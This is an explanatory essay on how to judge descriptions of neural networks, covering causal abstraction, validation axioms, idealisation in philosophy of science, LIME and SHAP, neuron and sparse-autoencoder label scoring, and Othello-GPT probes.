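Geiger and colleagues use an imperfect match between algorithm and network to describe mistakes. They imagine a network that the matching-pairs algorithm describes almost perfectly, except that one mismatched pair puts the network in the state that normally goes with a matching pair, and the network gives the wrong answer. They find it natural to say that this state misrepresents the pair as matching, and that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer. This would meet the last of Harding's three criteria.

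We can produce such a fault in the small network by changing the weight between the first digit and h₁ from 1 to 0. The pair 1, 0 then leaves h₁ and h₂ both at 0, as a matching pair would. The network gets the 4 inputs that begin with 1, 0 wrong and the other 12 right. Swaps of the first pair's units score 75% on average, but the average alone doesn't show that every failure comes from a source that begins with 1, 0.

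But another algorithm describes the faulty network perfectly. Its first step checks whether the first pair either matches or is 1 followed by 0. This is the disjunction problem again, as in "a horse, or a cow at night". Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the network carries out the algorithm that fits perfectly. They suggest that the imperfect one might still explain more, because a larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and correct them, and because simpler algorithms may generally predict better.

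The appeal to simplicity doesn't settle the case of the faulty network. Two binary digits match or are 1 followed by 0 exactly when the first is at least as large as the second, and that property is about as simple as matching. The network may be detecting matches incorrectly or comparing the digits' sizes correctly. The swaps can't show which, so a researcher who claims misrepresentation also needs evidence about what the network is for.

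### Testing the intermediate steps directly

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers, but the equation for an exact transformation requires all the variables of H to agree. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) criticise the score for this reason in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* and propose four axioms that also check the intermediate steps.

They divide the network into successive parts and the description into the same number of steps. One map, α, extracts concepts from the network's state, much as a probe does. Another, γ, turns concepts back into a state that the rest of the network can use. Each axiom requires agreement on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, so a smaller ε means a better description.

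| Axiom | What the researcher does | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| prefix equivalence | runs the network and the description from the start up to the same point | the concepts at that point |
| component equivalence | reads the concepts off the network just before one part, then applies the matching step | the concepts just after that part |
| prefix replaceability | replaces everything up to some point with the description's steps | the network's output |
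| component replaceability | replaces one part with the matching step | the network's output |

The tests of whole prefixes are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of four steps is wrong on a different 10% of inputs, a description that is 90% accurate when each step is tested alone could be wrong on 40% of inputs after all four.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. They had trained it to decide whether a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its letters makes it true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five letters, and the network judged 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. The researchers concluded that the network's first block parses the formula into clauses. They also concluded that the second block tries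 out assignments, of which there are only 32, and that the network answers "satisfiable" if any of 34 units becomes active.

The first block gives a clear example of both a harmless omission and a false attribution. A description that listed the two letters in each clause, without their order, matched the network's state on every test formula. Adding which letter came first raised ε to 0.849. The order has little effect on the network's second block, and "A or B" means the same as "B or A".

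The researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 units. In the simpler one, each unit becomes active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which account for assignments that make a unit less active. The table gives the upper 95% confidence limit on ε as a percentage.

| | Simpler description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| formulas with a wrong state for at least one of the 34 units | 30.9% | 18.2% |
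| outputs that changed when the description replaced the network up to this point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simpler description would do better on a test of outputs alone, but the decision trees are much closer to what the units do. Even the trees get at least one of the 34 units wrong for nearly a fifth of the formulas, though that is a strict standard. The low figures for outputs are also partly due to the map γ. The researchers counted a unit as active above 0.5, but had to set active units to 2 when they put the concepts back into the network. Without that increase, the replacement changed about 13% of outputs for the simpler description and 25% for the trees.

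Whether a description matches the computation also depends on how finely the researcher divides up the states. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing description of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. It says that the network converts the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them, and picks the answer that fits best. When the researchers treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, the match was perfect. When they instead rounded the values of the second step to one decimal place, the match failed on every input. The description captures the differences that affect the answer but not the exact numbers, so researchers who report a match should say which they tested.

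### What the steps add to single effects

The two networks that pair the digits differently show most clearly what this view adds. Changing any one digit always reverses the answer in both networks, so a test of single effects cannot tell them apart. LIME has the same limit by design. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, it gives identical explanations for models that behave identically, whatever happens inside them. An algorithm can also express combinations that single deletions miss, such as the rule "wolf if there is snow or a pale sky".

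Knowing the steps also helps predict what a network will do with new inputs. The two networks agree on every input made of zeros and ones, but we can use their algorithms to find inputs on which they will differ, such as the digits 1, 0, 1, 2. Neither neighbouring pair matches, so the first network should answer "yes", and the formulas confirm that it does. A network that correctly compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth would find one match and answer "no".

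Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of prediction. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating such variables inside language models helped predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

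Such predictions hold only for inputs on which the network follows the algorithm. Given 200, 0, 1, 0, the small network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and answers "no", although neither pair matches. It makes this error when one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. "It checks whether the pairs match" is therefore a faithful description for zeros and ones but not for some larger numbers, and tests on zeros and ones would not have revealed the error.

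### The cost of proposing an algorithm

A test of single effects needs only a list of concepts, but to test the steps, someone must first propose an algorithm and say where in the network each step takes place. Palumbo and colleagues had to study which parts of a formula the network attended to and fit decision trees to its units, even though the network had only two blocks and computer scientists completely understand the problem it solved. The proposal may leave a lot out, which reduces the work. To test "the user is a beginner", a researcher might propose only that the conversation sets one variable, the user's level, and that this variable sets how much the model explains. But researchers can only test proposals that somebody has thought of.

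Finding the right place is harder in trained networks because they usually spread a concept over many units. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which two units store two binary digits after a rotation by 20 degrees. The digits 1, 1 become 1.28 and 0.60, and the digits 0, 1 become 0.34 and 0.94. If a researcher tries to change only the first digit of 1, 1 by replacing the first unit's value with its value for 0, 1, the units hold 0.34 and 0.60. These values correspond to digits of about 0.12 and 0.68, so both digits have changed and neither is correct. If the researcher rotates the units back before the swap and rotates them again afterward, only the first digit changes.

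Geiger and colleagues report that this step was necessary for a network trained on the puzzle with pairs. Researchers could not match the algorithm to separate groups of units, but they could match it after rotating a hidden layer. Most work on language models also assumes that some linear map, such as a rotation, will reveal the concepts. However, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found information stored nonlinearly in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

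If more complicated maps are allowed, the researcher may have constructed the match rather than found it in the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that computes whether the first pair of digits matches but never uses the result. It computes the final answer directly from all four digits, so changing the unused result does not affect the answer. To imitate the change "the first pair does not match", a researcher has to set that result to "no" and also rewrite the rule for the answer, so that the answer is "yes" if the second pair does not match and "no" if it does.

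They are willing to say that even this system carries out the matching-pairs algorithm, because the researcher can still control it in every way the algorithm describes. They concede that many people will feel it does not, and attribute that feeling to a sense of what makes a good explanation. In their view, a match explains the system only if it also helps predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. Their view depends heavily on this further requirement, because the test is trivial to pass without any limit on the maps.

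## The view that a partly false description can still explain

The four views described so far differ on what a description must be true to, but on all of them a false claim is a fault. Some philosophers of science reject this assumption, because scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas as particles that never interact. Real particles do interact, yet the law helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air. Perhaps engineers can explain neural networks with partly false descriptions too, but they would need a way to tell which false parts are harmless.

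### Leaving out and distorting

Philosophers distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealisation, which deliberately describes something falsely. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, quote Martin Jones's definitions from 2005: idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth". Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, makes almost the same distinction. He adds that every description leaves something out, whereas a scientist could at least try to say only what is literally true. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, finds the distinction in the work of several other philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Arnon Levy.

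Abstraction is therefore omission, and idealisation is a kind of false attribution. Someone who idealises knows that the claim is false and has a reason for making it, unlike someone who mistakes the husky for a wolf.

London's Tube map leaves out most of the city and shows winding tunnels as straight lines. Neither matters to passengers who want to know where to change trains, but a builder who wants to know what lies under a house needs another map.

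In practice, it is hard to separate leaving something out from saying something false. Godfrey-Smith points out that a physicist who wants to leave friction out of an equation usually has to treat it as absent, which is false. LIME does the same when it gives a patch of the picture a weight of zero. Sánchez-Dorado gives the example of Marie Tharp, who mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, but then had to draw how the mountains would look without it, including shadows from sunlight that never reaches them. She also exaggerated heights by a factor of 40 relative to widths, because the ridge would otherwise have looked almost flat.

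Sánchez-Dorado also reports the philosopher Collin Rice's argument that leaving out one factor usually distorts others, as when a biologist ignores the environment and so misjudges what genes contribute to development. The same can happen with a classifier. Suppose snow adds 0.5 to its score for "wolf" and a pale sky adds 0.3, and the two always occur together in an engineer's photographs. If she leaves out the sky when fitting a weight to snow, she will get 0.8, even though removing only the snow would lower the score by just 0.5.

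In *Abstract and Complete*, Elliott-Graves (2012) defends abstraction against the charge that it always misrepresents. She argues that the charge applies to the idea that abstraction produces something non-physical, and has less force when abstraction just means leaving details out. The engineer's case partly supports this. "Snow raises the score" is incomplete but true, and she makes an error only when she reports 0.8 as the effect of snow.

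Leif Hancox-Li, whom Sánchez-Dorado also cites, thinks that nobody can separate omissions from distortions in general without first deciding which omissions are harmless for the purpose at hand. If he is right, both need the same test.

### When a distortion makes no difference

On Michael Strevens's minimalist account, an explanation should pick out the difference-makers and may distort anything else. According to a review of his book *Depth*, he finds them by starting with an accurate model of an event's causes and keeping only the influences that made a difference to whether it happened.

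The ideal gas law is the standard example. It states that

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Physicists can allow for interactions between particles by adding terms:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

where B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas, n/V is small and the extra terms almost vanish. Suppose the first of them is −0.005 at ordinary pressure. Ignoring it then changes the predicted pressure by about half a percent. If someone compresses the gas to 50 times that density at the same temperature, the term becomes −0.25, and ignoring it is no longer harmless.

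Sullivan notes that the simple law remains useful even though a longer, more accurate equation exists, because the simple law shows that the interactions hardly matter, which the longer equation obscures.

According to Doyle, Egan and colleagues, the ideal gas law is arguably at the center of the debate about whether understanding requires truth, and writers on all sides cite it as support. They place Strevens between the opposing sides. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes him as tolerating the false parts because they concern "details that do not matter to the explanatory target".

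Suppose someone explains why the classifier labelled the husky photograph "wolf" by saying "the background is plain white". This is false, since real snow has shadows and texture. But any light background at the bottom of the picture was enough for "wolf", so the answer should stay the same if an engineer painted the background plain white. The distortion is harmless because the shadows and texture made no difference to the answer.

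But the answer should also still be "wolf" if the engineer gave the animal a wolf's muzzle. Read literally, the permission to distort whatever makes no difference therefore covers the muzzle too. The second explanation is misleading because it presents the muzzle as the reason for the answer. Further edits can show that it isn't the reason. Replacing the white background with dark grass should change the answer to "husky", while replacing the wolf's muzzle with a husky's should change nothing.

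A harmless distortion must therefore not misdescribe the factors that make a difference to the outcome, or imply that any other factor makes a difference. The ideal gas law meets the second condition because a physicist who sees the interactions between molecules set to zero knows to ignore them. The equivalent for the classifier would be to describe the animal as a grey blob, so that the reader knows to ignore its details.

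### Whether explanations of black boxes must be wrong

The disagreement about AI began with a stronger claim by Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models, which are too complicated for anyone to follow, in high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons, which Sullivan quotes, was that explanations of such models "must be wrong". If a simple model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, and if it differs on any input, it is wrong there.

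Will Fleisher (2022) defended methods such as LIME by comparing them with idealised scientific models. As Sullivan summarises his argument, these methods simplify, mark which factors made the difference, and concentrate on one causal pattern. LIME simplifies by using a short weighted sum, greys out the patches the viewer can ignore, and considers only pictures close to the original.

The last of these points goes further than the minimalist account allows. Drastically altering a patch that LIME ignores might change the model's answer. The patch would then be a real difference-maker that LIME leaves out because the patch lies outside the pattern of interest.

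Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation. But she thinks he shows only that these methods aim at minimalist idealisation, and she wants researchers to check whether they achieve it. Part of Rudin's argument holds whether or not they do. If a simple model is as accurate as the black box, the success of idealisation in physics gives a bank no reason to prefer the black box.

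Sullivan's example of a failed idealisation is a model of nitrogen pollution built in 2021 by RIVM, the Dutch national health institute. To save computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. It later removed the limit because the model overstated how much farms contributed to the pollution.

Suppose a road and a farm each release 10 units, and 6 of the road's units land more than 5 km away. With the limit, the model counts 4 units from the road and 10 from the farm, so the farm's share rises from 50% to 71%. The limit might have been harmless in a model of pollution beside a road, but it failed here because it distorted the quantity people wanted to know.

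### Five features to evaluate

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, lists five features of an idealisation. The idealisation succeeds only if each feature meets its own standard and all five fit together.

| Feature | What researchers must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| purpose | what the explanation is for | understanding a decision, or reversing it |
| idealisation practice | how they simplify, and why that suits the purpose | minimalist idealisation |
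| ideals | which values govern the practice | simplicity, and isolating the difference-makers |
| rules | how to test whether an explanation meets those ideals | the answer stays the same without the factors it treats as irrelevant |
| user-facing explanation | what readers see and what they conclude from it | a notice that the list of reasons is simplified |

The purpose of an explanation is often vague. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. Sullivan observes that patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings trust depends on understanding the reasons. An explanation could therefore support one kind of trust without supporting the other.

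The last feature matters more for AI than for physics. The ideal gas law works partly because its users know roughly where it fails. A loan applicant who sees a list of reasons hasn't been trained to recognize where the list is inaccurate, so a distortion that would be harmless to an engineer may mislead her.

Sullivan gives three options for the rules. Let b be the black box, e the simplified model, X the full set of input features, and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

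| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features taken from I |
| prob | the chance that a chosen rule holds for an input is above a threshold t |

The map rule compares only answers. Sullivan cites a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often agreed less often than that. Even perfect agreement would not show that the simplified model gave the right reasons.

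Elimination tests the reasons more directly. The earlier classifier needs only snow or a pale sky to answer "wolf". For a photograph with both, an explanation might wrongly treat both as irrelevant because removing either one alone changes nothing. Elimination catches this mistake because it also requires the answer to stay the same when both are removed together. But it accepts an explanation that names only the snow and another that names only the sky, so it can approve two explanations that give different reasons for the same answer.

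Applying it also takes a lot of computation, because an explanation that treats 20 patches as irrelevant leaves more than a million combinations of patches to remove. Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured elimination. The insertion tests that Kumar and Ahuja criticise come fairly close, since they check whether the original answer returns while the lower-ranked concepts are still missing. But these tests insert the concepts in only one order and use unnatural pictures.

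Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail as minimalist idealisations. Besides the low agreement, she cites the attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values. She ran no experiments, and an attack shows that a method can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails when nobody is attacking it. Her conclusion is better supported for the map rule than for elimination.

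One remedy is to use several idealised models together. Chemists, for example, use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions contradict each other. An auditor could similarly compare explanations from LIME, SHAP and other methods. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. Someone would also have to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and Sullivan warns that several explanations at once can confuse ordinary users.

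### How purpose changes the verdict

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change to the input would have changed the model's answer. Supporters argue that it cannot be false, because it comes from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which of the many possible changes to mention, and that this choice can mislead.

She separates two questions that an explanation might answer. The model-model question is how well the explanation represents the black box. The model-world question is how well a model represents the world.

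Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant's savings are at least as large as her debts. An applicant has savings of $8,000 and debts of $12,000, and the bank tells her that she would have received the loan with debts of $8,000. This is true of the model. But if she repays $4,000 out of her savings, she will have savings of $4,000 and debts of $8,000, and the model will refuse her again. The explanation treats savings and debts as independent, which does no harm when the aim is to understand the model but makes it bad advice for an applicant who would repay her debts from her savings.

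Good advice therefore needs a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. According to a survey by Karimi and colleagues (2020) that Sullivan cites, most work on such advice does not aim for one. She thinks a method by Karimi and colleagues that works with incomplete causal knowledge might succeed.

Suppose the applicant's age contributed most to the refusal. She cannot change her age, so advice on how to get the loan has to leave it out. Sullivan accepts this omission if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice, not the reason for the refusal. But if the applicant wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, she needs to know that her age was the main factor.

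An engineer debugging the model can tolerate other errors. Sullivan suggests that the prob rule may suit this work, while a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one. An explanation that is right for 95% of decisions gives the engineer a pattern worth investigating, but it gives applicants in the other 5% a false reason, and they have no way of knowing that it is false.

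In the husky example too, whether a description is good enough depends on its purpose. "The background is plain white" is good enough for predicting the classifier's answer, but an engineer who wants to repair the training data needs to know that the wolves stood on snow. If she relies on the first description and adds pictures of huskies against white walls, the classifier may still mistake huskies on snow for wolves.

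### Showing that a distortion is harmless

Defending a distortion on the minimalist account requires showing that the distorted factor made no difference. The evidence has to come from the edits and interventions that supporters of the causal views use, and these are better for showing that a factor matters than for showing that it doesn't.

In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice raises a more general form of this problem. He argues that accounts like the minimalist one assume that we can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, that we can separate what matters in the world from what does not, and that the accurate parts correspond to what matters. But in most idealised models, he argues, the assumptions interact, so the whole model is distorted.

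The network that compares pairs of digits shows how this can affect a test. Changing any single digit reverses the network's answer, but describing the input 0, 0, 0, 1 as 1, 1, 0, 1 changes two digits and leaves the answer at "no". A test that checked each distortion separately would reject this description, even though the two distortions together are harmless.

Physicists can check the ideal gas law by adding the omitted interactions back, term by term. Nobody has a similar series of increasingly accurate, readable descriptions for a large neural network. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set too high a standard for restoring what a model leaves out, and that scientists can justify an idealised model without doing so. For a classifier, a partial check might be to restore one omitted factor, such as the pale sky, and see whether the description's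 predictions improve. Engineers also have an advantage over physicists, since they can run the original network on as many edited inputs as they like.

Godfrey-Smith describes a characteristic error in which people pretend that some feature is absent, find that the simplified description works well, and conclude that the feature does not exist. An engineer who predicts the husky classifier's answers by treating every animal as a grey blob could make this error and conclude that the classifier's internal state carries no information about the animal. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network often based its answers on the background, but it could still tell the birds apart.

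## How specific a concept name the evidence supports

None of the five views settles how specific a description's words should be. Suppose a feature responds to photographs of huskies on snow. An engineer might label it "dog", but "animal", "husky" and "canine in snow" also fit all those photographs. The labels make different predictions about which other photographs the feature will respond to, so choosing between them requires evidence from other kinds of pictures.

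### Coverage and precision

The numbers in this example are invented. In a set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show animals, including 80 that show huskies and 100 that show canines in snow (some show both). A feature fires (its value rises above zero) on 100 photographs: 60 of huskies and 40 of wolves, all in snow.

A label's coverage is the share of the feature's firings for which the label is true. Its precision is the share of the label's cases on which the feature fires. Its overlap is the number of photographs where the label is true and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

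| Label | Coverage | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| "animal" | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |
| "canine in snow" | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |

"Animal" is true every time the feature fires, but it predicts the firings poorly because the feature doesn't fire on 900 of the 1,000 animals. "Husky" predicts the firings better but is false for 40% of them. "Dog" is no better than "husky", because the feature fires on no other breed of dog.

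"Animal" therefore merely omits details about each photograph, but it is false as a claim about what the feature detects.

The label "canine in snow" gets perfect scores, but so would "husky or wolf, in snow" or a list of the 100 file names. This is the disjunction problem again, so a good label should also be short and fit new photographs.

### Measures that favour labels of the wrong width

Many researchers measure only coverage or only precision. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures that earlier studies used or could have used. In perhaps the most common test, researchers show people the inputs on which a unit fires most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only coverage (called recall in that paper), so "animal" would get the highest possible score in the invented example. Other researchers generate new inputs from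 the label and check whether the unit fires. Measuring only precision favours labels that are too narrow, so "husky in snow" would score 1.00 although it misses all the wolves.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested each measure by spoiling a correct label. They removed half of the label's occurrences at random to imitate a label that is too narrow, and separately added extra occurrences to imitate one that is too wide. Only five measures reliably gave the spoiled labels lower scores, including overlap and the F1-score, which combines precision and coverage.

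Plain accuracy was not among the five, and the invented example shows why it can mislead. A label that is true of none of the photographs, such as "submarine", predicts that the feature will be inactive on all 10,000, which is correct for 9,900 of them. Its accuracy is 99%, compared with 91% for "animal".

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A label can also fit well because the inputs come from a narrow source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

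The researchers tested more neurons with sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the model's internal state showed patterns almost as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent a concept.

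Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each collection occupying its own region of BERT's internal states, where similar sentences lie close together. The top ten sentences from any collection therefore tend to resemble one another. The same could happen with the invented feature. If the only canines in a smaller set were huskies on snow, "husky", "canine" and "canine in snow" would all have perfect coverage and precision.

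### Checking written labels

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8.

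To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure coverage, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label fitted. Average precision was 0.64 and average coverage was 0.50, so even these high-scoring labels failed to fit half the firings on average. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

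The original score came from only ten texts, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 0.1% of texts, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues found almost no relationship between the original scores and their own (a correlation of −0.1). This result is less striking than it sounds, because they tested only labels with high original scores.

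The researchers also used interchange interventions to test whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. For example, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" with selected neurons set to their values for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should have answered "2001". Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, with numbers the only exception. Neurons whose firing closely tracked the relevant words did much better. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task, so a label could correctly describe when a neuron fires even though that neuron doesn't control the output by itself.

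Some of the labels were too vague to test properly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% contained "related to". One solution is to score the parts of a label separately, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for a model of protein structure. It checks the class of amino acid each label names, then the context the label adds. An engineer could check "canine" and "in snow" separately too.

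### Newer scores and untrained networks

Since 2024, much of this work has concerned features from sparse autoencoders. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use two tests that take less. In detection, a language model is given the label and identifies which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some words marked and judges whether the feature activates on those words. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the label concerns the tight end position in American football. Marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" and "men" are not. In SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a language model writes a label and then predicts which new texts activate the feature. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the score is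 the share of correct predictions.

These tests can still favour wide labels if the examples where the feature doesn't fire are chosen at random. Suppose someone tests the invented feature on 50 photographs where it fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. "Animal" is true of all the first group and about 9% of the second, so its accuracy is about 95%. "Husky" is false for 20 of the first group, so its accuracy is about 80%. "Animal" scores higher, even though its overlap with the firings in the full set is only 0.10, compared with 0.50 for "husky".

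Labels can score highly when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and tested the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random starting state every time it appeared.

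Many labels for features in the random networks may well have been correct. An untrained network still gives the same word the same starting state each time, so a feature can respond to that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they responded to more abstract concepts. If a feature fires on "river", a good score may therefore support the label "the word 'river'" without supporting the broader label "rivers". Choosing between these labels would require testing the feature on "stream", or on the word for "river" in another language.

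Similar doubts apply to the autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at their random starting values. Probes that read the five most useful features did only 3% to 8% worse with the partly random versions. The version that allowed small changes to its random parts reconstructed the model's states about as well as some fully trained autoencoders.

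### Shared labels and gaps

A label may correctly describe a feature and still not distinguish it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that people had written for 722 features in two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits. The label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven features.

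The labellers' notes suggest that some shared labels were too broad. They describe different features labelled "plural nouns" as firing in algebra, in scientific texts, or mainly on the objects of prepositions. McCann proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, because two features in different layers could both respond to every plural noun, and the label would then be right for both. A shared label matters more to an engineer who wants to remove one particular feature than to someone who only wants to know what the feature responds to.

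A sparse autoencoder can also produce features that no ordinary word describes accurately. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that is inactive when an "algebra" feature is active. Training favors using few features at once. Since algebra is always mathematics, the "algebra" feature can also carry the information about mathematics, and the "math" feature can stay inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this effect, called feature absorption, in a small artificial example and proves that it lowers the autoencoder's training loss.

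The precise label for this feature would be "mathematics except algebra", but the exception comes from the autoencoder and may not correspond to anything in the model. A label can therefore describe the feature exactly and still be misleading about the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that whether two features count as the same can depend on whether they are compared by when they fire, how they affect the output, or their written labels.

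### Mine and yours in Othello

The best-known case of two competing descriptions comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the board or the rules. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

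Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the kind of probe. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives their probes' accuracies at the best layer.

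| Labels | Kind of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's color from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and which player is about to move. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m × s = +1. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, am + bs + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can effectively multiply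 m by s.

Describing the board in terms of "black" and "white" is as accurate and as specific as describing it in terms of "mine" and "yours", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two without losing information. But "mine" and "yours" fit the model better, because they match a form that its later layers can use directly. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white seem the natural categories to someone looking at a board.

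They then tested whether the model used this information. In 1,000 positions, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal state to change the owner of one disc, and compared the model's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

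These interventions show that the model uses the information, but they don't by themselves rule out the labels "black" and "white". Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the state until a nonlinear probe's output changes to a different colour, reduced the errors almost as far, to 0.12. If black is about to move, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black. The labels lead to different predictions only if a researcher uses the same direction on both players' turns. The "mine" direction should then produce a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's.

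Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides further evidence from a stricter baseline. He first measured how accurately someone could guess the board from who placed each disc, without working out which discs had later changed colour. He called this accuracy the floor and calculated

share recovered = (probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model tracked changes of colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the remaining range. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45%, although Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did.

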